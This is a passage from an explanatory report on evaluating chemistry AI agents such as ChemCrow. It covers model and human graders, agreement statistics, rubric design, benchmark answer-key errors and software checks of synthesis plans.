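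The drop in the mark measures how much the grader responds to the error. In the earlier model of style and error detection, this drop equals the correctness effect, (*p* − *q*)*L*, for which the notebooks provide only a rough estimate. A harmless edit of similar size, such as replacing a compound's name with a synonym, would show whether the grader deducts marks for any unfamiliar wording.

Finally, graders from several model families should mark the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a useful design in which every grader family marks answers from every author family, but no grader marks its own answers. The design also records how predictable each answer is to each grader, so that the analysis can separate the effect of shared family from the effect of familiarity. For the ChemCrow tasks, the graders should include the original GPT-4 if it is still available.

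With two orders, two styles, three versions of each pair (no planted error, an error in ChemCrow's answer, or an error in plain GPT-4's), three graders and five repeats, the 13 tasks would need 2,340 grading calls. The possible results have fairly different meanings:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| After the swap, ChemCrow leads by about as much as plain GPT-4 did | Order produced the original result |
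| Plain GPT-4 leads in both orders, but not after the rewriting | Wording or layout produced the lead |
| Plain GPT-4 still leads after the rewriting, and planted errors cost almost nothing | The grader misses errors and rewards extra steps or explanations |
| Planted errors cost several points, but plain GPT-4 still leads | The grader can find at least simple errors, and other qualities outweigh them or the original errors are harder to see |
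| GPT-4 favours plain GPT-4, but graders from other families do not | The cause is specific to GPT-4, such as familiarity or its own mistaken chemistry |

More than one of these could be true. If the lead shrank by half after the swap and by half again after the rewriting, both order and style would have contributed. If graders from every model family favoured plain GPT-4, that would be evidence against familiarity with GPT-4's text as the explanation, but it would not rule out a preference for long answers or a gap in chemistry knowledge that all the graders share.

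Swapping the answer order takes the least work and should come first. One reversed call for each task, 13 in all, would show whether there is a large order effect. A few repeats in each order would help to separate a smaller effect from ordinary variation in the marks.

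## Chemists as graders

EvaluatorGPT looks unreliable because its scores contradicted those of four chemists, so this finding depends on how reliable the chemists' scores are. The chemists' knowledge of chemistry was far greater than GPT-4's in 2023, but they graded only a few tasks and worked from a sheet that ChemCrow's developers had prepared.

### The evaluation sheet

Bran and colleagues used OPSIN to help turn the names and SMILES strings in both systems' answers into drawings for the chemists' sheet. Chemists usually read a drawing much faster than a name, so this made errors easier to see. In plain GPT-4's route to Takemoto's catalyst, for example, the unwanted oxygen appears in drawing after drawing but is hard to spot in the long names in the text.

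The drawings probably helped ChemCrow on the harder tasks, because they exposed faults in the other system's routes. EvaluatorGPT had only the text, so part of its disagreement with the chemists may come from the drawings rather than the chemists' training. Giving a second group of chemists only the text would show how large that part is.

Some of plain GPT-4's answers were hard to draw because they contained faulty names. Bran and colleagues write that these answers needed "significant human interpretation" and that some allowed several readings.

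In the first step of the Takemoto route, for example, the product's name does not match the description of the reaction. The supplement's drawing follows the description and shows an ordinary protected alcohol, so anyone grading from it would see a sensible first step and miss the contradiction in the text.

That choice favored plain GPT-4, because a drawing based on the name would have made the answer look worse. In the hydrogen bromide task, plain GPT-4 described both products correctly but named both wrongly, so the same choice could decide the correctness score.

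ChemCrow's SMILES strings left much less room for interpretation than GPT-4's answers. ChemCrow's developers interpreted those answers themselves, presumably knowing which system had written them. If they always chose the reading more favourable to GPT-4, ChemCrow's true lead is larger than reported, because a user of plain GPT-4 would get no such help, but the lead could be smaller if they sometimes chose a less favourable reading. Two outside chemists could draw each answer independently, and the differences between their drawings would show how much depends on interpretation.

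Masking the style also has a limit, because the answers differ in content even without the phrases that gave the systems away. ChemCrow's Takemoto answer is a short recipe with amounts in millimoles and millilitres, a temperature and a stirring time, while plain GPT-4's is a six-step outline without quantities. Rewriting can't hide that difference without changing the chemistry.

A simple way to check the masking is to have each chemist guess which system wrote which answer. A chemist guessing at random would be right on about seven of 14 tasks, so 12 correct guesses would strongly suggest that the masking had failed. That failure could have biased the chemist's scores, but the guesses alone wouldn't show that it did.

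### What 14 tasks can establish

A sign test is a rough way to check whether one system's wins could be luck. Each task counts as a win for the system with the higher score, and ties don't count. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided, in either direction. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Wins out of 14 | Two-sided p |
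|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.057 |
| 12 | 0.013 |
| 13 | 0.002 |

One task can move the result across the significance threshold. The number of tasks the chemists scored is uncertain, and this can also change whether the result is significant, because 11 wins out of 13 gives a p-value of 0.022.

The chemists rated plain GPT-4 above ChemCrow on the tasks about DEET, paracetamol, aspirin and the two palladium catalysts, so ChemCrow won at most ten tasks, which gives a p-value of at least 0.18. The number of wins is therefore not enough to establish that chemists would prefer ChemCrow on most tasks of this kind.

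The sign test ignores the size of each win, though, and ChemCrow's advantage came from the harder tasks. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes size into account by ranking the tasks by the size of the difference in score. If ChemCrow won ten tasks and its four losses were the four smallest differences, p would be about 0.005. If the losses were the sixth to ninth smallest, p would be about 0.17. The loss on the palladium catalysts was only 0.4 points. The margins of the other three losses should be in the article's raw data file.

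A non-significant result would also be weak evidence against ChemCrow. Even if ChemCrow would win 75% of such tasks in the long run, it would get the required at least 12 wins out of 14 only about 28% of the time.

Counting the 56 ratings separately makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. If ChemCrow had won 11 of the 14 tasks and all four chemists had agreed on every task, it would have 44 favourable ratings out of 56. A sign test on the ratings would then give a p-value of about 0.00002, while a sign test on the tasks would give 0.057.

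In practice the chemists would agree only partly. The number of independent ratings that the 56 are worth is roughly

*n* = 56 / (1 + 3*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between two chemists' ratings of the same task. With no correlation, the 56 ratings are worth 56. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 22, and with perfect correlation they are worth 14. At 0.5, a confidence interval should be about 1.6 times as wide as one that treats all the ratings as independent.

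Recruiting more chemists would not help much. With *ρ* at 0.5, ratings of 14 tasks by any number of chemists would carry no more information than 28 independent ratings. Doubling the number of tasks would double that limit.

These calculations also assume that the 14 tasks are a fair sample of the work chemists would give an agent. ChemCrow's developers wrote the tasks partly to show what the tools could do, and no statistical test can correct for that.

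### Measures of agreement

The simplest way to compare two graders is percentage agreement, the share of answers they mark the same. It can be high by chance, since two graders who each passed 94% of answers at random would agree on about 89% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

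For kappa, *C* comes from how often each grader gives each mark, as in the 89% just mentioned. When nearly every answer passes, *C* is close to 1, and a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply.

To avoid this problem, the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1, which uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For pass-or-fail marks, *C* is 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average share of passes. This *C* is small when nearly all answers get the same mark. Gwet reasoned that graders mostly guess on answers they find hard to classify, and a lopsided set probably contains few of those.

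Here are two invented sets of 100 answers, each marked by two graders who disagree on eight:

| | Nearly all pass | Half pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 90 | 46 |
| Only the first passes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second passes | 4 | 4 |
| Both graders fail | 2 | 46 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

If the purpose of grading is to catch bad chemistry, it would be a mistake to dismiss the 0.29 as an artefact and report the 0.91 instead. In the first set, each grader failed six answers, but only two of those were the same. The graders agree very well about which answers are fine but poorly about which are wrong, so a study should publish the four counts along with any coefficient.

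Exact agreement is too strict a test for scores from 1 to 10. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so scores of 8 and 9 count as closer than scores of 2 and 9.

### How far experts agree

Even with narrow questions, experts disagree quite often. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. Two experts graded responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks. Their average kappa was 0.589, which would correspond to the same verdict on roughly 79% of the criteria if about half were met.

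In the same study, an independent expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. This figure looks far better than the previous one, but it measures something else. The expert who wrote each criterion had in effect already voted for it, and kappa is 0 whenever one of two graders gives every item the same mark.

Whole answers leave more room for disagreement. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams in German law on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by 6.47 points on average, and only 42% of grades fell within one point of that exam's mean.

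The 6.47 is partly due to the large panel, since more graders means more chance of an extreme mark. Both figures fit a standard deviation of about 1.7 or 1.8 points. Four graders with that spread would typically differ by about 3.6 points from highest to lowest, which is still a lot on a scale where 4 is a pass.

Chemists probably agree more than lawyers do about whether a route reaches its target, but they may not agree more about how many points to deduct for a missing temperature. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test for language models with 2,500 expert-written questions, offers some evidence on matters of fact. It reports an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% overall and about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The rate is 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count as disagreement. These disagreements are about short final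 answers, and a synthesis plan gives graders many more things to disagree about.

A clear scale can remove some of the disagreement. The developers of Coscientist, another GPT-4 chemistry agent from 2023, graded instructions for making compounds like this:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | very detailed and chemically accurate |
| 4 | detailed and accurate, but without quantities |
| 3 | correct chemistry, but no step-by-step procedure |
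| 2 | extremely vague or unfeasible |
| 1 | incorrect, or did not follow the instructions |

A score below 3 counts as a failure. The scale gives points for detail only if the chemistry is correct. Plain GPT-4's route to Takemoto's catalyst could not score above 2, however fluent it was, while ChemCrow's recipe would probably get a 5.

Coscientist's developers call the labelling "inherently subjective". For example, if a reaction gives mostly the wrong product and a trace of the right one, one chemist could call it incorrect and another unfeasible, both of which are failures, while a more lenient chemist might pass it as correct chemistry with a poor yield.

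The raw scores from the ChemCrow experiment should be enough to calculate how closely its four chemists agreed, which would also give a value for *ρ* in the formula above.

### Errors in experts' answers

Agreement among experts would not prove their grades correct, because several of them can miss the same mistake. The best evidence on expert error comes from audits of test questions. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. It found about 29% incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

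That is higher than the 18% disagreement rate, but "misleading" is a broad category and the two checks worked differently. Both rates are high for questions written by specialists.

The way the test was built explains some of it. According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, and contributors could win prize money. The organisers also wanted questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a mistake in its answer key passes that filter easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

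*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of the whole test, passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Among the chemistry questions that did not pass unchanged, 67.3% of the final answers were valid but 70.3% of the worked explanations were not. An expert can evidently reach the right answer and explain it badly, which matters for a panel that scores reasoning separately from correctness.

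Among the repaired questions, 56.5% of the wording defects in chemistry problems were errors in notation or terminology that changed or obscured the meaning. In another question, the author used the wrong molecular masses for a protein and a lipid, and the numbers given could not all be true.

Physics benchmarks have similar problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 86 of the failures to faults in the question or its answer key and eight to the model. They also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test on the theory of solids and liquids.

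Careful specialists make these mistakes too. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), leading physicists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations with solutions. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected one in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

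Ansari and colleagues chose their 98 questions because the model had failed them, so 86 out of 98 is not the error rate of the whole test. Checking only the disagreements also misses any mistake that an expert and a model both make, because the answer is marked correct and nobody looks at it again.

Writing a solution is also a different task from grading one. ChemCrow's chemists had two answers and could look for faults in each. They may still have missed some, such as the cis mistake in both answers on the palladium catalysts, though they may have seen that one and thought it trivial.

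Averaging scores is a poor way to handle an error that most graders miss. If one chemist of four notices that a step is impossible and deducts five points, the average falls by only 1.25. Whether the step can work is a question of fact, so the other three would probably change their marks after seeing the objection. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams propose repairs independently before other experts made the final decision. Graders could similarly score the work separately, then discuss any claimed error.

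### Fluent answers and the cost of expert time

Chemists may give answers extra credit for good writing, as GPT-4 can. The ChemCrow results contain some indirect evidence for and against this. On Takemoto's catalyst, the chemists rated ChemCrow's short recipe highly and were not swayed by plain GPT-4's longer, more fluent answer. But they rated the two systems' reasoning as similar overall, even though several of GPT-4's routes contradicted themselves from one step to the next. The chemists may have overlooked the contradictions because the writing was fluent, or they may have scored the general strategy and counted the faulty steps under correctness.

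Researchers could measure how much polished wording raises chemists' marks by giving half of a panel of chemists a flawed route in plain wording and the other half the same route in polished wording, then comparing the average marks. The panel would need to be fairly large because individual graders vary so much.

Panels are usually small because expert time is expensive. Bran and colleagues say that relying on human graders limited how fast and how widely they could measure ChemCrow's performance. If four chemists each grade two answers to each of 14 tasks, they produce 112 gradings. At five minutes each, the limit for reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, these take a little over nine hours in total. At an hour each, which is more realistic for someone checking every step of an unfamiliar route, they take almost three working weeks.

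Harder problems take longer to grade. Chandra and colleagues estimate that one of their calculations takes a world expert up to about a day, and one of the researchers needed about a day to adapt a calculation from his own earlier paper. GPT-6 Astra solved the problems for less than $3 each on average, but an expert who wants to check such an answer independently may have to do most of that day's work themselves.

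How a study divides its experts' hours also affects what it can establish. The same 112 gradings could have covered 56 tasks instead of 14 if only one chemist had graded each task. A sign test would then reach significance with wins on 36 of the 56 tasks (64%), rather than 12 of 14 (86%). But the study couldn't measure how far the chemists agreed unless two of them graded some of the same answers.

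## Reference answers and rubrics

To judge an answer, EvaluatorGPT could use only its own knowledge of chemistry and the rival answer. A developer can help a grader by asking a chemist to solve each task in advance, then giving the grader either the solution as a reference answer or a rubric based on it.

A reference answer changes much of the grader's job from judging chemistry to comparing texts. A grader given a correct route to Takemoto's catalyst would not need to follow plain GPT-4's six steps atom by atom. It could detect that the chemist starts from a ring with two nitrogens, while GPT-4 starts from a ring with a nitrogen and an oxygen. Krumdick and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o human-written references can make a large difference to its grading.

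Their questions had unambiguous answers, but a synthesis task usually has several correct answers. For example, the one-step and two-step routes to DEET both work. A grader that compares them will find a difference, as it would with the two routes to Takemoto's catalyst, and it needs some knowledge of chemistry to tell whether a difference is harmless or would make the synthesis fail.

Short answers are easier to grade. In a sample chemistry problem from the olympiad set of *FrontierScience*, the reference gives an unknown compound's structure as a systematic name, a SMILES string and an InChI (another text notation for molecules). The grader can compare the answer with the reference in the same form, and only has to decide whether the two are equivalent.

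### Two syntheses of banana flavouring

Suppose the task is to plan a synthesis of 10 g of isoamyl acetate from isoamyl alcohol. The chemist writing the reference answer chooses the usual teaching-laboratory method, heating the alcohol with acetic acid and a little strong acid as a catalyst. This produces isoamyl acetate and water. Because the reaction is reversible, the chemist uses extra acetic acid to increase the yield, then washes out the leftover acid and distils the product.

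Answer A is a two-sentence plan to heat 10 g of isoamyl alcohol with a slight excess of acetic anhydride, a more reactive relative of acetic acid, then wash with sodium bicarbonate solution and distil. Answer B is much more detailed. It follows the reference and explains each step well, except that it removes the leftover acid by heating the mixture for an hour with excess sodium hydroxide solution.

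Here is a rubric that the chemist might write from the reference, with the marks for both answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses acetic acid as the second ingredient | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Names an acid catalyst | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses excess acetic acid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses at least 6.8 g of isoamyl alcohol | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Removes leftover acid, then distils | 2 | 2 | 2 |
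| Total | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Answer A would work, but Answer B would fail because hot sodium hydroxide breaks isoamyl acetate back into the alcohol and a salt of acetic acid, so the user would distil mostly starting material. Any careful grader following the rubric would still give these marks, which rank Answer B above Answer A.

Answer A lost six points because the first three criteria describe one method instead of what any method has to achieve. Answer B kept all its points because the chemist never imagined that someone would heat the product with sodium hydroxide. A revised rubric could deal with both problems:

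| Revised criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a suitable partner for the alcohol, such as acetic acid or acetic anhydride | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives conditions under which the two react well | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses at least 6.8 g of isoamyl alcohol | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Removes leftover acid, then distils | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Includes a step that destroys the product or makes a different one | −10 | 0 | −10 |
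| Total | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The negative criterion follows Akyürek and colleagues, whose experts in law and finance weighted each criterion from −10 to 10 and reserved −8 to −10 for errors that make a response fundamentally invalid or harmful. Each criterion also had to test one thing, have a true-or-false answer, and contain all the information needed to mark it.

The revised rubric breaks the last of those rules. To apply the negative criterion, a grader has to know what hot sodium hydroxide does to an ester, and a grader without that knowledge would still give Answer B full marks. The chemist could write "heats the product with a strong base" instead, which almost any grader could check, but that would catch only this one mistake. Specific criteria like this depend on the writer foreseeing each error, and broader criteria that cover more errors require the grader to know more chemistry.

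The pass mark matters too. The research problems in *FrontierScience* have ten-point rubrics written by scientists, and a response passes if it earns at least seven points. In one chemistry rubric, a correct explanation earns 1 point and a partial one earns 0.5. This scoring suits a question that asks for an analysis, where an answer with three gaps may still be useful. It suits a synthesis plan less well, because if the rubric gave one point for each step of a ten-step route, a plan with three impossible steps would pass.

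### Vague answers that match

A grader with a good reference answer can still be too lenient. *MSQA* (Cheung, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,757 graduate-level questions in materials science, each with a reference answer of about 150 words. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the reference and graded it correct, mostly correct or incorrect, with the first two counted as a pass. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in about 77% of cases.

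They also tried the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and the pass rates rose enormously:

| Model that answered | Passed by GPT-4o | Passed by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Llama 3) | 60.5% | 96.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.3% | 95.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 46.4% | 92.3% |

GPT-4o-mini tended to accept long or vague answers. For example, it passed a general explanation of hydrogen bonds as an answer to a question about how a particular hydrogen bond affects the shape and stability of a sulfur-containing molecule. It also passed an answer that described a solid electrolyte as an anode, an error that GPT-4o caught. A solid electrolyte is the material that carries ions through a battery, while the anode is one of the battery's electrodes.

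The three models rank in the same order under both graders, so a reader who looks only at the ranking might miss the problem. But the gap between first and last shrinks from 14 points to 4, and anyone who takes the pass rates as the share of correct answers would be badly misled.

The pass rates from GPT-4o's grading depend heavily on the middle category, "mostly correct". Of the 1,063 answers it passed from the DeepSeek model, it labeled 37 correct and 1,026 mostly correct. Its instructions allowed the "mostly correct" label for an answer that conveys the main idea despite missing details or slight inaccuracies. This is reasonable for an explanation of why a material conducts well, but it could pass a synthesis of DEET that puts a methyl group in the wrong position.

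GPT-4o wrote the reference answers by merging drafts that it and two other language models had based on published papers. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 50 and found that about 93% were correct, relevant and coherent. The grader's prompt nevertheless described the references as validated by experts.

### How far graders match experts

Two studies of graders without references or rubrics provide a rough baseline. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to compare pairs of long answers based on scientific literature, then gave 2,000 of these pairs to model graders. The best grader, OpenAI's o3, chose the researchers' preferred answer 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a separate sample of 400 pairs, two researchers from similar fields agreed 82% of the time.

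*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) provides the other baseline. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field, and GPT-4 compared the same pairs. The experts often objected to inaccurate or harmful advice that GPT-4 overlooked. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred simple language that a client could follow.

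Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in both fields. With 25 questions, that is a difference of one question, so it is very weak evidence that the instruction helped.

Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts and three model graders mark the same responses against the same expert-written criteria. Two of the model graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

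| Study | Help given to the grader | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | none | 64% | 75% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, mental health | none | 60% | 72% |
| Zhao and colleagues, o3 | none | 65% | 82% |
| Akyürek and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | specific criteria | kappa 0.605 | kappa 0.589 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, o4-mini | specific criteria | kappa 0.603 | kappa 0.589 |
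| Akyürek and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | specific criteria | kappa 0.535 | kappa 0.589 |

The percentages and kappas are on different scales, but the comparison within each study is fair. Model graders without help fell at least 11 points short of the experts, while two of the three with specific criteria matched them. On another measure, which gives equal weight to the criteria a response meets and those it fails, the experts scored slightly higher, at 0.813 against 0.802 for GPT-4.1. The studies also covered different subjects and models, so the rubrics may not explain all of the difference between their results.

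A more basic limit of this result is that the experts and the graders agreed about whether a response met each criterion, which is a narrower question than whether the response was good. Two chemists and a model grader who marked Answer B with the first banana rubric would all give it 10 out of 10, even though the synthesis would fail. To find a missing criterion, someone has to judge the answers without the rubric and examine the cases where that judgment differs from the rubric score.

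*FrontierScience* reports that model judgements made with its rubrics did not meaningfully differ from human ones, but this statement is too general to compare easily with the figures above. The paper also acknowledges that a rubric is less objective than a check on a single number, and that the results depend on how capable the grader is. Its grader was GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, a much stronger model than the GPT-4 behind EvaluatorGPT.

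Some developers ask experts to check a grader's marks instead of marking the answers themselves. In *SciAgent* (2025), which presents a system for solving science olympiad problems, a language model graded the system's complete output using the official solution and marking scheme, then human experts reviewed the marks. This saves a lot of time, but a reviewer who has seen a mark of 8 may accept it even if they would have given a 5 on their own, so the experts' approval is weaker evidence than independent marks would be.

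The closest evidence for chemistry agents is still Xie and colleagues' audit of ReTRACE's synthesis routes, in which software did part of the checking.

### Ratings of questions in ChemExplain

The highest agreement figures in chemistry are for rating test questions, rather than grading answers. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,180 multiple-choice questions, each of which shows a molecule or reaction and asks which of its features best explains an observed effect. GPT-5.2 helped screen the questions by rating each from 1 to 5 on whether the wrong options were plausible, the question was meaningful, only one answer was defensible, and a reader needed the picture. Eight chemists then rated 600 of the accepted questions in the same way.

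GPT-5.2's agreement with the chemists averaged 0.919, and the chemists' agreement with each other averaged 0.913. On individual qualities, GPT-5.2's agreement ranged from 0.861 (need for the picture) to 0.948 (wrong options). All of these ratings are about how well someone wrote a question. They are no evidence of whether GPT-5.2 can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, so they don't support the use of a grader for synthesis plans.

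Even as a measure of question quality, 0.919 is less impressive than it looks. It is a Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-5.2 had already rejected the questions it rated below 4 on average, so most of the remaining ratings were 4s and 5s. If a chemist gave half of the questions a 4 and half a 5, a grader that gave every question a 5 without reading it would have an AC2 of about 0.95 with that chemist and an average error of half a point. GPT-5.2's average error was 0.55 points.

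GPT-5.2 evidently did better than that on the whole set, because it found some weak questions. In a small test that is more persuasive than the headline figure, the chemists also rated 60 of the rejected questions without knowing that GPT-5.2 had rejected them. Their ratings averaged 3.68, the same as GPT-5.2's.

### A legal exam with the correct analysis supplied

The clearest example of a grader failing despite good materials comes from Polish law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment. The official examining committee graded the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

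| Author of the judgment | Use of legal provisions (out of 30) | All substance (out of 90) | Style and language (out of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, committee's marks | 0 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o's marks | 28 | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, committee's marks | 0 | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o's marks | 28 | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, committee's marks | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
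| Bielik 2.6, GPT-4o's marks | 28 | 77 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50 points, so GPT-4o passed three judgments that the committee failed. Its style marks for GPT-4.1 and Claude were within a point of the committee's, but its style mark for Bielik, a small Polish model, was far too generous. The marks for substance disagreed almost completely. The committee found misapplied and even non-existent provisions and gave all three models zero for their use of the law, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30.

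This resembles EvaluatorGPT's 9 for the impossible route to Takemoto's catalyst, but GPT-4o had the right answer in its prompt, so lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation here. The breadth of the criteria may explain the mark. A single item worth 30 points covered whether a judgment used existing, necessary and applicable laws. To mark it properly, GPT-4o had to list the provisions in the judgment, compare each one with the analysis and decide how many points to deduct for each error. It could instead give a mark for the general impression, which was good. The committee members admitted that the judgments had at first seemed legally valid to them too.

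If that explanation is right, a rubric that named each required provision and assigned it separate points should sharply lower GPT-4o's marks. Karp and colleagues' results can't confirm this, since they cover only three judgments and one set of criteria. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might do the comparison properly without such a rubric.

### The replacement test

A developer who has agreement figures must still decide how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a yes-or-no test of whether a model could replace one of the experts on a panel. The test needs at least three experts and between 50 and 100 answers that they have marked.

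The test leaves out one expert at a time and compares that expert's mark and the model's mark with those of the remaining experts. Suppose three chemists give a synthesis plan 8, 7 and 4, and the model gives it 7. When the third chemist is left out, the model differs from the other two by 1 and 0 points, while the third chemist differs from them by 4 and 3, so the model is closer on this plan.

Repeating the comparison for every plan gives two numbers. Let *f* be the share of plans on which the model is at least as close as the chemist, and *h* the share on which the chemist is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats the chemist if a statistical test shows that

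*f* > *h* − *ε*

where *ε* is an allowance for the lower cost of a model's marks, and is usually 0.2 when the people on the panel are experts. If *h* were 0.70 and *f* 0.55, for example, the model could still win, provided there were enough plans to rule out luck. The share of chemists it beats is its winning rate, and it passes with a rate of 0.5 or more.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. That is encouraging, but with 24 combinations per dataset, it is fairly easy for at least one to pass.

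The test also takes the panel's collective view as the standard. In the example, the third chemist may have given a 4 because only they noticed that a step was impossible. In that case, the model wins the comparison because it missed the same error as the other chemists. The panel could avoid this by discussing such disagreements before the test.

Nagl and colleagues applied the test to graders of German law exams. Their main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, received a reference solution and a rubric with ten parts, from the correctness of the result to the formalities. The test set had 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person working with AI and one by a language model. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each solution without knowing its source, and the person who wrote the case also marked the solution.

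Measured against the case writer's mark, GPT-5.4-mini did as well as three of the five reviewers on the human-written solutions. This gave it a winning rate of 0.60, which was enough to pass. On the model-written solutions, it beat none of the reviewers. The winning rate was also lower on the model-written solutions for the five other graders that Nagl and colleagues tried.

The small sample may explain part of this drop. Only 15 of the solutions were model-written, so each reviewer marked about nine of them on average, compared with about 18 human-written ones. With so few marks, even a good grader would struggle to beat any reviewer convincingly. The pass is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

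Other results support this, however. GPT-5.4-mini's marks correlated with the reviewers' at 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones. The drop was similar for the correctness of the result alone. Nagl and colleagues also found more disagreement when a solution reached its outcome by different reasoning from the reference, the legal equivalent of an alternative synthesis route.

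Compared with the human reviewers, the grader was slightly harsh on solutions that shared many words with the reference, so it was not simply rewarding repetition of the reference's wording. A likelier explanation is that language models write fluent solutions whose faults are harder to find than those in students' solutions. Whatever the cause, a developer should test a grader on the kind of answer it will mark. For a chemistry agent, that means using agents' answers rather than relying on good results from students' exam papers.

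The ChemCrow study had enough experts for the replacement test but too few answers, since each of its four chemists marked at most 28. Asking every chemist to mark 50 or more would be expensive. *AltRA-Test* (2026) reduces that expense by letting different experts mark different answers. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human marks for each answer, replaces one with the model's mark, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. About 100 answers are often enough, and models passed in roughly half of the real cases. If two marks per answer were enough, 100 answers would need 200 gradings, less than twice the 112 in the ChemCrow study.

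## Checking chemical claims with software and experiments

Even with a good rubric, a model grader relies on its own judgment of an answer. Software can check many of the claims in a synthesis plan more directly. For example, it can check whether a name matches a structure or whether a step's products contain atoms that were not in the reactants. Experiments can then test whether the reaction works. These methods would have caught several errors that EvaluatorGPT rewarded, but they can miss other errors.

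### A checking procedure for synthesis plans

The first step is to extract every molecule from the answer and record its role in each reaction. This usually requires a language model, because chemists write plans in ordinary prose. The model must copy names exactly, since correcting a faulty name would hide the error. A program can enforce this by checking that each extracted name appears word for word in the answer.

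OPSIN then converts each systematic name into a structure. It can't convert names that don't follow systematic naming rules, such as DEET. For those, the program can search a database. ChemCrow's lookup tool searches a database before it tries OPSIN, but a grader should try OPSIN first, because a database may list a wrong name as a synonym for the right compound.

A molecule can have several correct SMILES strings. For example, `CCO` and `OCC` both represent ethanol. RDKit, a free chemistry library, rewrites each string in a canonical form, so a program can compare molecules by comparing text. This removes the confusion over the two DEET routes, because "m-toluoyl chloride" and "3-methylbenzoyl chloride" have the same canonical SMILES, `Cc1cccc(C(=O)Cl)c1`.

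The program next checks the atom balance. In the DEET step, 3-methylbenzoyl chloride (C₈H₇ClO) and diethylamine (C₄H₁₁N) contain every atom in DEET (C₁₂H₁₇NO), plus one hydrogen and one chlorine that leave as hydrogen chloride. Chemists often omit by-products like this, so the program can't require equal totals. It can instead require that every atom in the product come from a listed ingredient.

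Even that rule needs an exception for hydrogen. In the palladium task, GPT-4 gave ChemCrow's prediction tool the starting compound and palladium but no hydrogen gas. The tool still returned the right product, but a strict atom count would have rejected it because it has four more hydrogen atoms than the starting compound.

For the other elements, the rule works well. It would stop plain GPT-4's route to Takemoto's catalyst at the fourth step, which is one nitrogen short. A strict count would also flag the leftover oxygen, though a program that allows for unlisted by-products might accept it as one.

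The program then checks that each step's product is the next step's starting material. If a route has branches, the program follows each one to the step where they join.

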